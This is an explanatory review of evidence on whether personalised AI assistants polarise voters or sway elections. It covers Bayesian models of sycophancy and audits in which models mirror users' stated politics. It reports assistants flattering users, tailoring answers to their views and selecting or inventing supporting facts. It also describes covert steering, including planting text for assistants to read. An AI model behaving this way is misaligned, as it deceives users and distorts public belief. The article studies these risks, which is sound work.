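# Personalised AI assistants, political polarisation and elections: what the evidence shows

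## What personalised assistants are and why people worry about politics

A personalised assistant is a chatbot, built on a language model, that adapts its answers using stored or inferred information about the user. A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of writing to predict text. Its developer then trains it further, in a stage called post-training, to hold a conversation, follow instructions and decline some requests. The best-known assistants are ChatGPT (from OpenAI), Claude (from Anthropic) and Gemini (from Google), and all three can now carry information about a user from one conversation to the next.

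People ask these assistants about taxes, immigration and candidates as well as recipes and spreadsheets. One fear is that an assistant that adapts to each user will tell conservatives and progressives different things, pushing them further apart. Another is that a company, a government or a campaign could use an assistant to change how people vote. Public debate often treats these fears as one, but they involve different mechanisms, so evidence for one may not support the other.

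### How an assistant comes to fit its user

A personalised assistant usually uses the same model everybody else gets, but the company's software adds different text before each user's question. Part of that text is the system prompt, a hidden set of standing instructions from whoever runs the service. Another part is information about the user. The model then replies to the added text and the question together.

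Users can write some of this material themselves. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes custom instructions as direct guidance on what the assistant should know and how it should respond ("I'm a nurse, keep it short"). Memory takes less effort and carries information from past conversations into new ones. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of short notes, which ChatGPT wrote mainly on a strong cue such as "remember that". A year later the company added a background process that reads past chats and builds a profile of the user from them, and in June 2026 it rebuilt the whole feature around that process.

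Users rarely decide what an assistant saves in its memory. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the ChatGPT histories of 80 people who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. They searched the messages that triggered the 2,050 saved memories for commands like "remember" or "note that", and found one in only 4% of cases. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports a similar share, 4.6% of 7,051 memory updates. These figures don't show whether users objected, but an assistant can save a passing political remark without being asked.

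It is harder to tell how much of what assistants remember is political. In the data from Dash and colleagues, 7% of memories held information from the categories that European law treats as especially sensitive. Those include political opinions, but health was by far the most common. Explicit politics was therefore probably a small part of what ChatGPT saved, though knowing someone's job, home town and church makes it much easier to guess how they vote. Claude's memory is on by default for individual users but leaves out politics, religion and health unless the user switches them on, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. That setting only governs what Claude saves, not what a user reveals in the current conversation. ChatGPT shows users a summary of what it remembers, but OpenAI says the summary may omit details that still affect answers.

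A third party can also write the profile. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day study at Google DeepMind with 992 people in three groups. For one group, the researchers turned each person's answers to a long intake survey into a short description and placed it in the prompt. Even a one-line profile can change a model's answers. In *Filter bubbles and affective polarization in user-personalized large language model outputs* (2023), Lazovich told an early version of ChatGPT that the user was a Democrat or a Republican, then asked it for facts about politicians. The descriptions were warmer when the politician belonged to the user's party, although nothing in the prompt told the model to adapt.

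Operators can adjust how much an assistant personalises its answers. Two sample prompts in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) place a list of memories before the question. One instructs the model to use a memory only where it is clearly relevant. The other instructs it always to look for a connection, and to tailor "examples, emphasis, and framing" even when the question is factual. Such tailoring hardly matters for a recipe, but it matters for a question about immigration, where much of the disagreement is about emphasis and framing.

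Unlike the other methods, training changes the model. The developer collects people's choices between pairs of answers and adjusts the model to produce more of the preferred kind. In principle, the developer can do this for one user or one group. Akbulut and colleagues cite a study in which people preferred models trained this way to models that only had a profile in the prompt. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) lists such training alongside two methods that leave the model unchanged: putting user information directly into the prompt, and searching an external store for relevant memories.

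People tend to like answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to agree, even if every user gets the same model. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user.

Suppose two people ask an AI assistant whether a higher top rate of income tax would hurt the economy. One has spent months getting its help with payroll for a small roofing firm, and the other is a hospital social worker who has used it to draft letters for a tenants' group. Neither has ever mentioned a political party. An assistant without memory would give them much the same answer, apart from chance variation. A personalised one might begin the roofer's answer by discussing business owners who pay the tax on their firm's profits, and the social worker's by discussing what the revenue could fund. Every sentence in both answers could be true. The assistant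 could also go further and tell the roofer that the tax is a bad idea and the social worker that it is a good one. Or it might change only the examples and give both the same conclusion, which most people would consider good teaching.

### What polarisation means, and how to read the numbers

Issue polarisation is the distance between groups' positions on policy. Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of people on the other political side. The two can change separately, so people can strongly dislike the other party while agreeing with half of its policies. Surveys often measure affective polarisation with a "feeling thermometer", on which 0 is cold, 50 is neutral and 100 is warm.

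Suppose left-wing voters average 70 on a 0 to 100 scale of support for the tax and right-wing voters average 40, a gap of 30 points. If the groups move to 73 and 37 after a month of using their assistants, the gap has grown to 36 points and issue polarisation has risen. If both groups instead move up by 5, to 75 and 45, the gap is still 30. An assistant that persuades everybody in the same direction can therefore affect an election without increasing issue polarisation.

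Persuasion studies mostly report effects in percentage points, where one point is one step on a 0 to 100 scale. If people who talked to a chatbot average 53 and a control group averages 50, the effect is 3 points. The same effect could result from everyone moving by 3 points or from 6% of people moving by 50 and the rest not moving at all, but only people who switch sides change a vote count.

To compare studies that use different scales, researchers usually express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out people's answers are. If answers on the tax question have an SD of 25 points, an effect of 3 points is 3 ÷ 25 = 0.12 SD. On a question where answers vary less and the SD is 10 points, the same 3 points would be 0.3 SD.

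### Three routes from assistants to political harm

In mirroring, the political form of sycophancy, the assistant shifts its answer towards the user's known or inferred views, as in the harsher version of the tax example. For mirroring to polarise a country, four conditions must hold. The assistant must pick up the user's politics. Its answers must then change in substance, beyond tone and examples. The user must ask about politics often enough for this to matter. And the agreeable answers must leave the user more extreme, more certain or more hostile than before. This last condition may not hold, because someone who hears an existing opinion repeated may keep it unchanged. In that case, mirroring wastes a chance to inform the user but does not increase polarisation.

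Sorting, which needs no memory, happens when people with different politics choose different assistants, much as they choose different newspapers. The assistants must differ noticeably in their politics, and users must care about this more than about price, quality or which assistant came with their phone. For sorting to influence users' politics, each assistant must also pull its users towards its own line, or at least shield them from the other one. A company could in theory offer sorting and mirroring in one product. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that ChatGPT should start from the middle and let users push it a long way: "If you're like, 'I want you to be conservative,' it should reflect you," as quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026).

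Steering is when someone other than the user makes the assistant push a political position. The developer could do it in post-training, an operator could do it with a line in the system prompt, and an outsider might do it by planting text where the assistant will read it. Steering can be overt, where the assistant argues for a side in a conversation about a political topic, or covert, where it slips the arguments into ordinary conversations without telling the user.

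Steering also depends on a chain of steps: someone must want to do it and have the access, the topic must come up, the user must accept the message, and the change must last until the vote. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) take the middle steps from the political scientist John Zaller, who split persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. They point out that most research on chatbots tests only acceptance, because the experimenter pays people to have the conversation. In one of their experiments, a chatbot's effect on attitudes to immigration policy fell from 0.36 points on a five-point scale straight after the conversation to 0.21 points five weeks later, so a little over half remained.

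The links multiply, so a large effect in a laboratory can shrink to a small one in an electorate. If any link is close to zero, so is the total effect. If one voter in five discusses the election with an assistant that someone is steering, these conversations move opinion by 5 points on average, and half of the change lasts until polling day, the shift across all voters is 0.2 × 5 × 0.5 = 0.5 points. Very few elections are close enough for half a point to decide them. These numbers are made up, and real ones may differ by a lot in either direction.

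### Earlier fears about search engines and feeds

Much of this worry is older than chatbots. In 2011 the American writer and activist Eli Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble". He warned that when search engines and social networks learn a user's tastes and show more of the same, people might stop seeing views that differ from their own, without knowing what the software has left out.

The Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018 added to these worries. Newspapers reported that this British consultancy, which had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz that also collected information on the quiz-takers' friends. The firm had boasted of matching political messages to personality. Fitting a persuasive message to facts about its recipient is called tailoring, or microtargeting when campaigns do it. Britain's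 data protection regulator later found that the firm had mostly used well-known methods and that some of its own staff doubted how well they worked. Nobody has shown that the firm changed the result of an election. The case shows how alarming tailoring can sound, but it provides little evidence of how well tailoring works.

Better evidence came from a set of experiments around the 2020 US election, in which academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the filter bubble directly. For three months, they reduced how much a random subset of 23,377 consenting users saw from friends, pages and groups on their own political side. This content made up 54% of the control group's feed and 36% of the treated group's. Eight measures of attitudes, including affective polarisation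 and ideological extremity, did not detectably change, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), from the same project, describes a blunter change, in which users saw posts in chronological order instead of the order the algorithm chose. On Facebook, uncivil posts fell by 43% and posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 69%, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*. Again, neither issue polarisation nor affective polarisation changed measurably.

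These results weakened the case for the simple version of the filter-bubble theory, but they have limits. Three months during a bitter campaign is a short time to undo habits formed over many years. And Nyhan and colleagues only reduced like-minded content, partly for ethical reasons, so they did not test the effect of increasing it.

Two later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, suggest that feeds can affect political attitudes. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, moved hostile and anti-democratic posts up or down in users' feeds during the 2024 campaign. This shifted users' feelings towards the other party by 2 points on the 100-point thermometer. The result is compatible with the Facebook study, which could not have ruled out an effect this small (0.08 SD, given an SD of 25 points).

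Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned 4,965 active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithm became 4.7 points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. Switching it off had no comparable effect, apparently because users kept following the accounts the algorithm had led them to. The chronological-feed experiment on Facebook and Instagram had only switched the algorithm off, so it could have missed influence the algorithm had already had. The effect on X was closer to steering than to a filter bubble, though, because the algorithm moved opinion in one direction and had no detectable effect on which party people identified with.

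### Why a conversation is not a feed

A feed can only rank what other people have written. Political posts made up about 7% of what the typical Facebook user saw in 2020, and when Nyhan and colleagues reduced posts from like-minded sources, most of what replaced them came from sources with no clear leaning. An assistant isn't limited to existing posts. It can write an argument for one reader, about that reader's roofing firm for example, and answer the reader's objections. Dash and colleagues describe older platforms as mediating between people who make content and people who consume it, and assistants as taking part in the conversation itself.

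People may also trust an assistant more than other sources. In interviews mentioned by Columbia Journalism Review, all 20 participants preferred AI to going directly to a news publisher, partly because they thought it was less biased. The sample is tiny, but if that belief is common, people would be less likely to question a slant in an assistant's answers than the same slant in a partisan's post. The answers are also private, so they aren't seen by researchers or by friends who would have objected to a post.

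Other differences make an assistant look safer than a feed. A feed shows people politics whether or not they want it, whereas an assistant mostly responds to questions. An assistant can also disagree with its user patiently and cite sources, which few people's feeds do. So neither the null results from Facebook nor the alarm that preceded them settles the question for chatbots.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

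No single study covers a whole route. Formal models derive what would follow from assumptions about how an assistant answers and how people learn. They can show that a mechanism is logically consistent and which assumption the result depends on most, but not that real people behave that way. Tests of assistants ask the same question under different user profiles and compare the answers. These tests are cheap enough to repeat with every new AI model and provide evidence on the early steps of mirroring, but they can't show how voters respond because no voter reads the answers.

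Experiments on people can establish cause and effect because participants are randomly assigned to chatbots. But participants talk about politics because they are asked to, so the experiments don't show whether they would do so on their own. Surveys and chat logs show how often politics comes up and with whom, though they can't separate an assistant's influence from the traits of the people who choose to ask it about politics. A field experiment, which builds the treatment into weeks of ordinary use, covers more of the steps between everyday use and a change in views than any other method, but it tests only one chatbot on one issue. Reported incidents show that someone tried to influence people, but rarely how many changed their minds. Tests of remedies mostly show whether a new rule or design changes an assistant's answers, and less often whether it affects the people who read them.

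Nearly all of this evidence goes out of date quickly. Lazovich tested a model from June 2023, and the chatbots in the experiments by Chen and colleagues ran on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are several generations old. How much a particular assistant flatters people may change with its next update, although findings about how people respond to flattery may hold for decades.

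## Formal models of an assistant that tells people what they want to hear

How much an assistant's agreement changes someone's belief depends partly on how informative they think that agreement is. They have good reason to grow more confident if they believe the assistant judges every question on its merits, but almost none if they think it agrees with everybody. Formal models express this mathematically, mostly with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief.

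### Two users and one claim

Suppose the roofer gives a probability of 0.6 to the claim that a higher top rate of income tax would hurt the economy, and the social worker gives it 0.4, so they lean slightly in opposite directions. The assistant can detect which way each user leans. It confirms that leaning with probability 0.8 when it is right and 0.7 when it is wrong, so its agreement is only weak evidence that the user is right.

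When the assistant agrees with the roofer, there are two possible explanations. Either the claim is true and the assistant has confirmed a correct leaning, or the claim is false and it has confirmed a mistaken one. Bayes' rule compares the probabilities of the two. A naive roofer, who thinks that the assistant confirms wrong leanings with probability only 0.2, should reason like this:

(0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.48 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 0.86

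An informed roofer, who knows that the true figure for wrong leanings is 0.7, gets a very different answer from the same reply:

(0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.48 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 0.63

The calculation for the social worker is the same, with the leaning reversed. When the assistant agrees, a naive social worker moves from 0.4 to 0.14, and an informed one only to 0.37. Agreeing with both users therefore widens the gap between them from 0.20 to 0.71 if they are naive, and to 0.26 if they are informed.

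Even this slightly overstates the drift between informed users, because the assistant sometimes disagrees. Disagreement from an assistant that usually flatters is more informative than agreement, so it moves the informed roofer further than agreement did, from 0.6 to 0.5. Averaging over agreement and disagreement gives the following gaps after each user has received one answer.

| Assistant | What the users think it is | Gap before | Average gap after |
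|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (confirms wrong leanings with probability 0.2) | Honest | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Flattering (0.7) | Flattering | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Flattering (0.7) | Honest | 0.20 | 0.42 |

The flattering assistant behaves identically in both of its rows, so the difference between them comes entirely from what users believe about it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) gives a more general version, in which the assistant shifts an honest reading of the evidence in the user's direction and users subtract the shift they expect. In this model, two people who disagree end up closer together on average, and only flattery beyond what they expected works against that.

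Users who know the assistant flatters them can avoid being misled by discounting what it says, but they learn little from it and end up about where they started. An honest assistant would have brought the two users closer to each other and to the truth.

### When people want one thing and suspect another

The tax example leaves out what the two users would like to be true. This matters a great deal in Egorov and Sonin's model (*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, 2026), where a person asks an assistant for political advice and the assistant tailors its reply to that person. The assistant has an incentive to pander, meaning to give advice the person will like. In real products, training on users' ratings could create that incentive.

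The person then decides how much of the advice to believe. Naive users take it at face value, so pandering can shift their beliefs a long way. Sophisticated users know that the assistant panders and allow for it. They avoid being misled on average, but they still learn less than they would from an honest adviser. Much as in the tax example, they can't tell which parts of a reply reflect evidence and which are meant to please, so they have to give all of it less weight.

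In the model, the assistant gives the worst advice to people who want one thing to be true but suspect another. It panders to what they want rather than to what they believe, and its messages can become extreme. Surprisingly, the incentive to pander is fairly weak for committed partisans, who believe their side's account of the world and also want it to be true, and the advice they get is relatively informative, according to *Will Talking Politics with AI Unite or Divide Us?* (2026), a research summary from Egorov's business school.

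An assistant that tells people what they want to hear could exaggerate more to someone who doubts the welcome answer than to someone who already believes it. Suppose two people ask how much money a tax rise would bring in. The evidence points to $5 billion, but both would like the answer to be $8 billion. One already believes it is $8 billion, while the other suspects it is closer to $2 billion. Each settles halfway between their earlier guess and what the assistant tells them. An assistant designed only to leave both believing $8 billion would tell the believer $8 billion, which overstates the evidence by $3 billion, and the doubter $14 billion, which overstates it by $9 billion. If it were also designed to give some weight to accuracy, it would give both people lower figures but still exaggerate more to the doubter.

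An assistant that tells people what they want to hear could affect polarisation because doubters often keep a party's supporters from all thinking alike. For example, a lifelong supporter may suspect that the party's flagship policy won't work. If the assistant talks them out of that doubt, the party has one fewer moderate, and if the same thing happens on the other side, the parties' average positions move apart.

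The model does not show how often this would happen. Egorov thinks that torn people are "probably most likely to reach out to AI". That is plausible, since people tend to ask about things they are unsure of, but it is a guess about users that would need to be tested with data from outside the model. The assistant would also need to distinguish wishes from beliefs, which people rarely separate when they type. For example, "I'm worried this tax will sink my firm" expresses both.

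### Evidence chosen to fit a guess

The assistant in the tax example had at least some information about tax. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) model an assistant whose replies contain no information about the world beyond what the user has already told it.

In one formal model, a user sees some initial evidence, settles on a hypothesis and shares it with a chatbot. An unbiased chatbot ignores the hypothesis and replies with examples drawn from reality. As the examples accumulate, the user's beliefs converge on the truth, or on whichever hypothesis under consideration is closest to it. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws its examples from the world as it would be if the user's hypothesis were correct. The user updates by Bayes' rule, and their only mistake is to assume that these examples come from reality. The argument doesn't require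 the user to think wishfully or ignore awkward facts.

Suppose 1,000 people all think it 60% likely that crime in their city is rising and 40% likely that it is falling. If they voice each view in proportion to how likely they think it is, about 600 will tell a chatbot that crime is rising and about 400 that it is falling. The chatbot shows examples of rising crime to the first group and examples of falling crime to the second. After enough examples, the first group is almost certain that crime is rising and the second that it is falling. Averaged across all 1,000 people, the believed probability that crime is rising is still about 60%.

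Batista and Griffiths prove the general version of this. The probability of each hypothesis is the same after the exchange as before it, when averaged over the hypotheses users might voice and the examples they might get back. Users become more certain, but as a group they get no closer to the truth. The result is rather alarming for polarisation, because everybody in the crime example started with the same opinion. The examples also appear, on average, as often as the users' own beliefs would predict, so they don't look suspicious.

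To test the idea, the researchers adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. They told 557 people recruited online that a hidden rule governed sets of three numbers, and showed them 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but people tend to guess a narrower one, such as "numbers that go up by two". In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, stated their best guess and rated how likely it was to be right, from 0 to 100. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied the sequences after the opening 2-4-6. In the three groups where the researchers told the chatbot how to choose sequences, all of them fitted the true rule.

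| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot with no instructions about sequences produced results statistically equivalent to those of the chatbot told to confirm every guess. Participants who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often. In a fifth group, the researchers told the chatbot to make people feel intelligent and correct but let it choose the sequences, and 11.8% of participants found the rule. The praise therefore did no obvious extra harm, which suggests that the choice of sequences mattered more than the tone.

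Most people failed to find the rule even with random numbers. The random numbers mainly made people doubt their guesses, which was right because most of the guesses were wrong. Among participants who never found the rule, those whose chatbot confirmed their guesses ended up 10.5 points more confident than they began.

The difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting sequences (8.4% against 14.1%) could be due to chance. Final confidence ratings were also missing for 16.1% of the random-number group but only 1.8% of the confirming group, so people who found the task frustrating may have dropped out at different rates in the two groups. I doubt that this explains the fivefold gap in discovery, but it could affect the gap's size.

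The puzzle is also very different from a political question. It took the median participant about five minutes, and participants had no loyalty to a rule about numbers and nobody else to ask. Batista and Griffiths say that political beliefs may be harder to shift because people hold them more firmly, but that the effect could also be stronger in politics because developers train their models heavily to avoid giving offence.

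### Spirals of false belief in ideal reasoners

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested how well an obvious remedy, warning people, would work on simulated users who reason perfectly. They were responding to reports of people who became convinced of outlandish things during long chatbot conversations, such as having made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Their model applies to any claim that is either true or false, and their running example is whether vaccines are safe.

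Each simulated user starts out 50% confident in a true claim. In every round, the user voices an opinion for or against the claim, choosing each side with a probability that matches their current belief in it. The chatbot then looks at two new facts, each of which points towards the truth with probability 0.6. When replying impartially, it reports one of them at random; when replying sycophantically, it reports whatever best supports the opinion the user just voiced, inventing it if necessary. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, and a user who has become more confident is more likely to voice the same opinion in the next round.

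The researchers gave the chatbot no goal of persuading users. They varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100%, ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting, and counted those in which the user ever became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. With naive users and an impartial chatbot, this almost never happened. It was significantly more common when 10% of replies were sycophantic. When all replies were sycophantic, users became sure of the falsehood in half of the conversations and of the truth in the other half. Which one they came to believe was a matter of luck, because the opinion voiced at the start set the direction.

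Limiting the chatbot to real facts reduced the number of spirals, but it still produced more than an impartial chatbot because it could choose which facts to mention. This matters for politics, where there are usually facts on both sides.

Warning users that the chatbot might flatter them also made false certainty much rarer. These simulated users did not know how often it flattered, so they had to estimate the rate from its replies while also working out the truth. False certainty was still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50% it declined, because constant agreement is easy to notice. For warned users, a sycophantic chatbot that used only true facts was more dangerous than one that made things up, probably because selective facts are harder to detect.

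Flattery can fool even a perfect reasoner who knows about it. Unlike the informed roofer in the tax example, these users don't know the exact rate at which the assistant confirms wrong leanings, so they can mistake a run of flattery for a run of evidence. Probability theory limits how often this can happen. Users who start at 50% can become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in a hundred, averaged over the levels of flattery they consider possible.

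If one in a hundred users were affected, the harm would be serious for a product with a billion users, and Chandra and colleagues make the same point about even smaller rates. The effect on the distance between two parties would be much smaller. If 1% of a party's supporters moved from 50 to 99 on a 100-point scale, the party's average would rise by about half a point. Only the simulations with naive users would imply large-scale polarisation.

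### The assumptions behind the results, and how to test them

The models' results therefore depend largely on users' naivety. To measure it, researchers would need to compare how often an assistant confirms people's mistaken political beliefs with how often its users think it does. Finding the actual rate would require users of different political leanings to ask the assistant questions with known answers. Audits of political slant provide part of this evidence. For example, the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) found that memory tilted answers slightly towards the user's own party. But these audits don't show what users assume about the answers they get.

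Five agreements in a row would raise the naive roofer's confidence from 0.6 to above 0.999, and even the informed one's to 0.75. Both figures treat each answer as separate evidence, but five answers from one assistant to five wordings of the same question are closer to one piece of evidence, and a careful user would count them that way. An experiment could randomly assign people to one, five or twenty conversations on a topic and test whether their confidence keeps rising or levels off.

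The simulated users also have no friends, newspapers or opponents, and outside information can undo much of the effect of flattery. If the naive roofer, now at 0.86, hears the opposite view from an honest source that is right 80% of the time, then by Bayes' rule the roofer's confidence returns to 0.6. One such report cancels one flattering answer, so the overall effect depends on how many of each the user hears. Diaries or browsing records could show how often people check political answers elsewhere, though people who check may differ in other ways from people who don't.

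In Batista and Griffiths's model, flattery replaces evidence, so users learn nothing, while in Conlon and Schwardmann's it is added to the evidence, so users with opposing views still move towards the same facts. Researchers could test which happens in practice by giving an assistant a new document that clearly favours one side of a dispute, then comparing its answers to users who lean each way. If both sets of answers shift towards the side the document favours, the assistant is passing on the evidence.

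All of these models are about claims that have a right answer. They apply much better to questions like whether a tax would reduce investment than to whether it would be fair. None includes dislike of the other side, so they have no direct bearing on affective polarisation.

Egorov and Sonin's result needs a different test, one that varies users' stated beliefs separately from their stated preferences. A researcher could write to an assistant as four people, one for each combination of expecting the tax to work or fail and hoping that it works or fails. If the model is right, the assistant should give the most distorted answers to the two people whose hopes conflict with their expectations.

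## Tests of whether assistants change political answers to suit the user

Researchers don't need to recruit voters to test the first two steps of mirroring, in which the assistant picks up the user's politics and changes its answers to match. They can ask a model the same political question under different user profiles, score each answer on a scale from left to right and compare the scores. Answers also vary by chance, so a good test repeats each question with the same profile to see how much the score changes.

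The tests differ most in how the model learns about the user. Some state the user's politics outright, while others give the model a long conversation and leave it to infer them. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) used ChatGPT's custom instructions and memory. The choice of method has a large effect on how much mirroring a test finds.

### Telling 21 models which side the user is on

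*LLMs are ideological chameleons* (Soares, de Almeida and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Campinas, tested 21 models in Portuguese on Brazilian politics. It used 56 pairs of opposing statements, with eight pairs on each of seven topics. Language models wrote the statements, and three other models all had to agree on which statement in each pair was left-wing and which was right-wing.

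Each model answered under three conditions. In one, it had no information about the user. In the other two, a one-sentence system prompt stated that it was "talking to a user who identifies with the left", or with the right. The model then rated a single statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree) and could add nothing else. Including repetitions, this produced 47,376 answers.

The researchers placed each model on a left-right scale by subtracting its rating of the left-wing statement in each pair from its rating of the right-wing one, then averaging the results over all pairs. The score runs from −4 (furthest left) to +4 (furthest right). Here is a made-up example with one pair about the top rate of income tax.

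| What the model knows about the user | Rating of "raise it" | Rating of "cut it" | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Left-wing | +2 | −2 | −4 |
| Right-wing | −1 | +1 | +2 |

The "chameleon index" adds up the two shifts away from the first row, ignoring their direction. This model moves 2 points for the left-wing user and 4 for the right-wing one, so its index is 6. The maximum is 8, and a model whose answers don't change with the user scores 0.

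All 21 models shifted towards the user's side. Google's Gemma 3 27B, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast were among those that shifted most, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3.2 shifted least. Most models shifted further towards right-wing users than towards left-wing users, usually far enough to cross the midpoint and endorse the right-wing side of statements on which they had started on the left. A model's size did not predict how far it shifted.

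A model can also get a low index by agreeing with almost everything, rather than by holding independent views. Each pair contains two opposing statements, so a model that agrees with all of them gets a position of 0 whoever is asking, and therefore an index of 0. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with more than 90% of the statements in every condition, so it must have endorsed both sides of at least four in five pairs.

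Answers changed most on the economy and security, and least on democratic institutions and on corruption and justice. Soares and colleagues suggest that safety training may make models' answers more stable on questions about institutions. But nearly all the models agreed with most statements about corruption and justice, whichever side the statements came from, so some of that stability may only mean that the statements were easy to agree with.

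The study provides strong evidence that models can mirror a user's politics, but weaker evidence about how much they do so in ordinary use. Few people state their ideology in an isolated sentence, and a model that receives only that sentence may treat it as a hint to adapt. The researchers also used the developers' programming interfaces, without the system prompts that companies add in their own apps. La Banca (2026) writes in a news report on the study, *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization*, that the models left out facts that conflicted with the user's view. The test could not have shown this, because the models only chose one of five options.

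An earlier German test had a similar result to the Brazilian one. In *German Voter Personas Can Radicalize LLM Chatbots via the Echo Chamber Effect*, Bleick, Feldhus and colleagues gave chatbots biographies of voters and politicians, and the chatbots responded with sycophantic answers. Biographies of supporters of some parties, such as the far-right Alternative für Deutschland, influenced the answers more than others did.

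### Where models stand when they know nothing about the user

When given no information about the user, 20 of the 21 models in the Brazilian study (all but Grok 4.1 Fast) fell left of the midpoint, some only slightly. Soares and colleagues warn against reading this as proof of left-wing bias, because the midpoint depends on how the statements are worded. If the right-wing statement in a pair is blunter than the left-wing one, a balanced model will look left-wing.

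Other tests with different questions have mostly found the same lean, though, so wording is unlikely to explain all of it. Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 conversational models, and most came out left of centre on most tests. Five models that had not gone through post-training did not show the lean, but their answers were too incoherent to establish whether post-training creates it. In a Danish test from early 2026, described in the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), several leading models responded to statements from Danish candidate questionnaires, and their positions were centrist or left of centre.

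Orientation tests make a model take a side, which it may not do when asked an open question. Brookings, a think tank that has used these tests on chatbots, calls them an imperfect proxy that oversimplifies political beliefs and can't capture long conversations. A Washington Post analysis in mid-2026 looked instead at how chatbots responded to controversial questions. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) reports that ChatGPT most often gave left-leaning arguments, while Gemini offered arguments from both sides.

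A political lean that most assistants share does not by itself push voters apart, because any influence it has should move both sides in the same direction. It also leaves less room for sorting, since users have little choice between left-wing and right-wing assistants, though Grok may give them that choice. The lean does affect mirroring, because a left-leaning model has to change its answers more to match a conservative's views than a progressive's.

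### When the model has to work out the user's politics

Real users reveal their politics only in fragments, if at all, so Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected real conversations for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. The researchers, from MIT and Penn State University, recruited 38 American students across the political spectrum. For two weeks, the students asked a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini whatever they would normally ask an AI, making 90 queries each on average. The researchers then gave these histories to several models and compared the answers with those the models produced without the histories.

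The study measured two kinds of sycophancy. It used personal advice to test for "agreement sycophancy", which is being too agreeable or flattering, and politics to test for "perspective sycophancy", which is mirroring the user's viewpoint.

For the advice test, the researchers adapted ten posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all ten. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Besides the full history, the researchers tested a memory profile, which summarised the user based on that history and came with an instruction to personalise.

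| Model | Sycophantic answers without history | Change with full history (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the five models, a short profile of the user raised agreement far more than the full conversation history it came from. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalise matters more than the facts about the user. Some of the increase was unrelated to the user, because agreement also rose when the researchers filled the history with unrelated synthetic conversations of the same length, by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama.

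The effect was much weaker in the political test. For topics such as abortion, immigration and taxes, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained one policy the US government could adopt. Each student saw two explanations per topic, one written with their history and one without, and rated how similar each was to their own views, from 1 (very dissimilar) to 4 (very similar). On average, the history made no significant difference to the ratings for either model.

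The researchers had each model guess the student's political views and asked the student how accurate the guess was. Claude's guesses were at least somewhat accurate for 45% of students and GPT-4.1 Mini's for 71%. When a guess was very accurate, students rated the model's explanations closer to their own views than when the model declined to guess, by about 0.4 points on a four-point scale for Claude and 0.24 for GPT-4.1 Mini. These differences are modest and show only a correlation, since students whose politics are easy to guess may also differ from the others in other ways.

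Students rated the two explanations differently in 48% of pairs. Some of these differences must be due to chance rather than tailoring, because a model asked twice for "one policy" on taxes can easily give two different policies.

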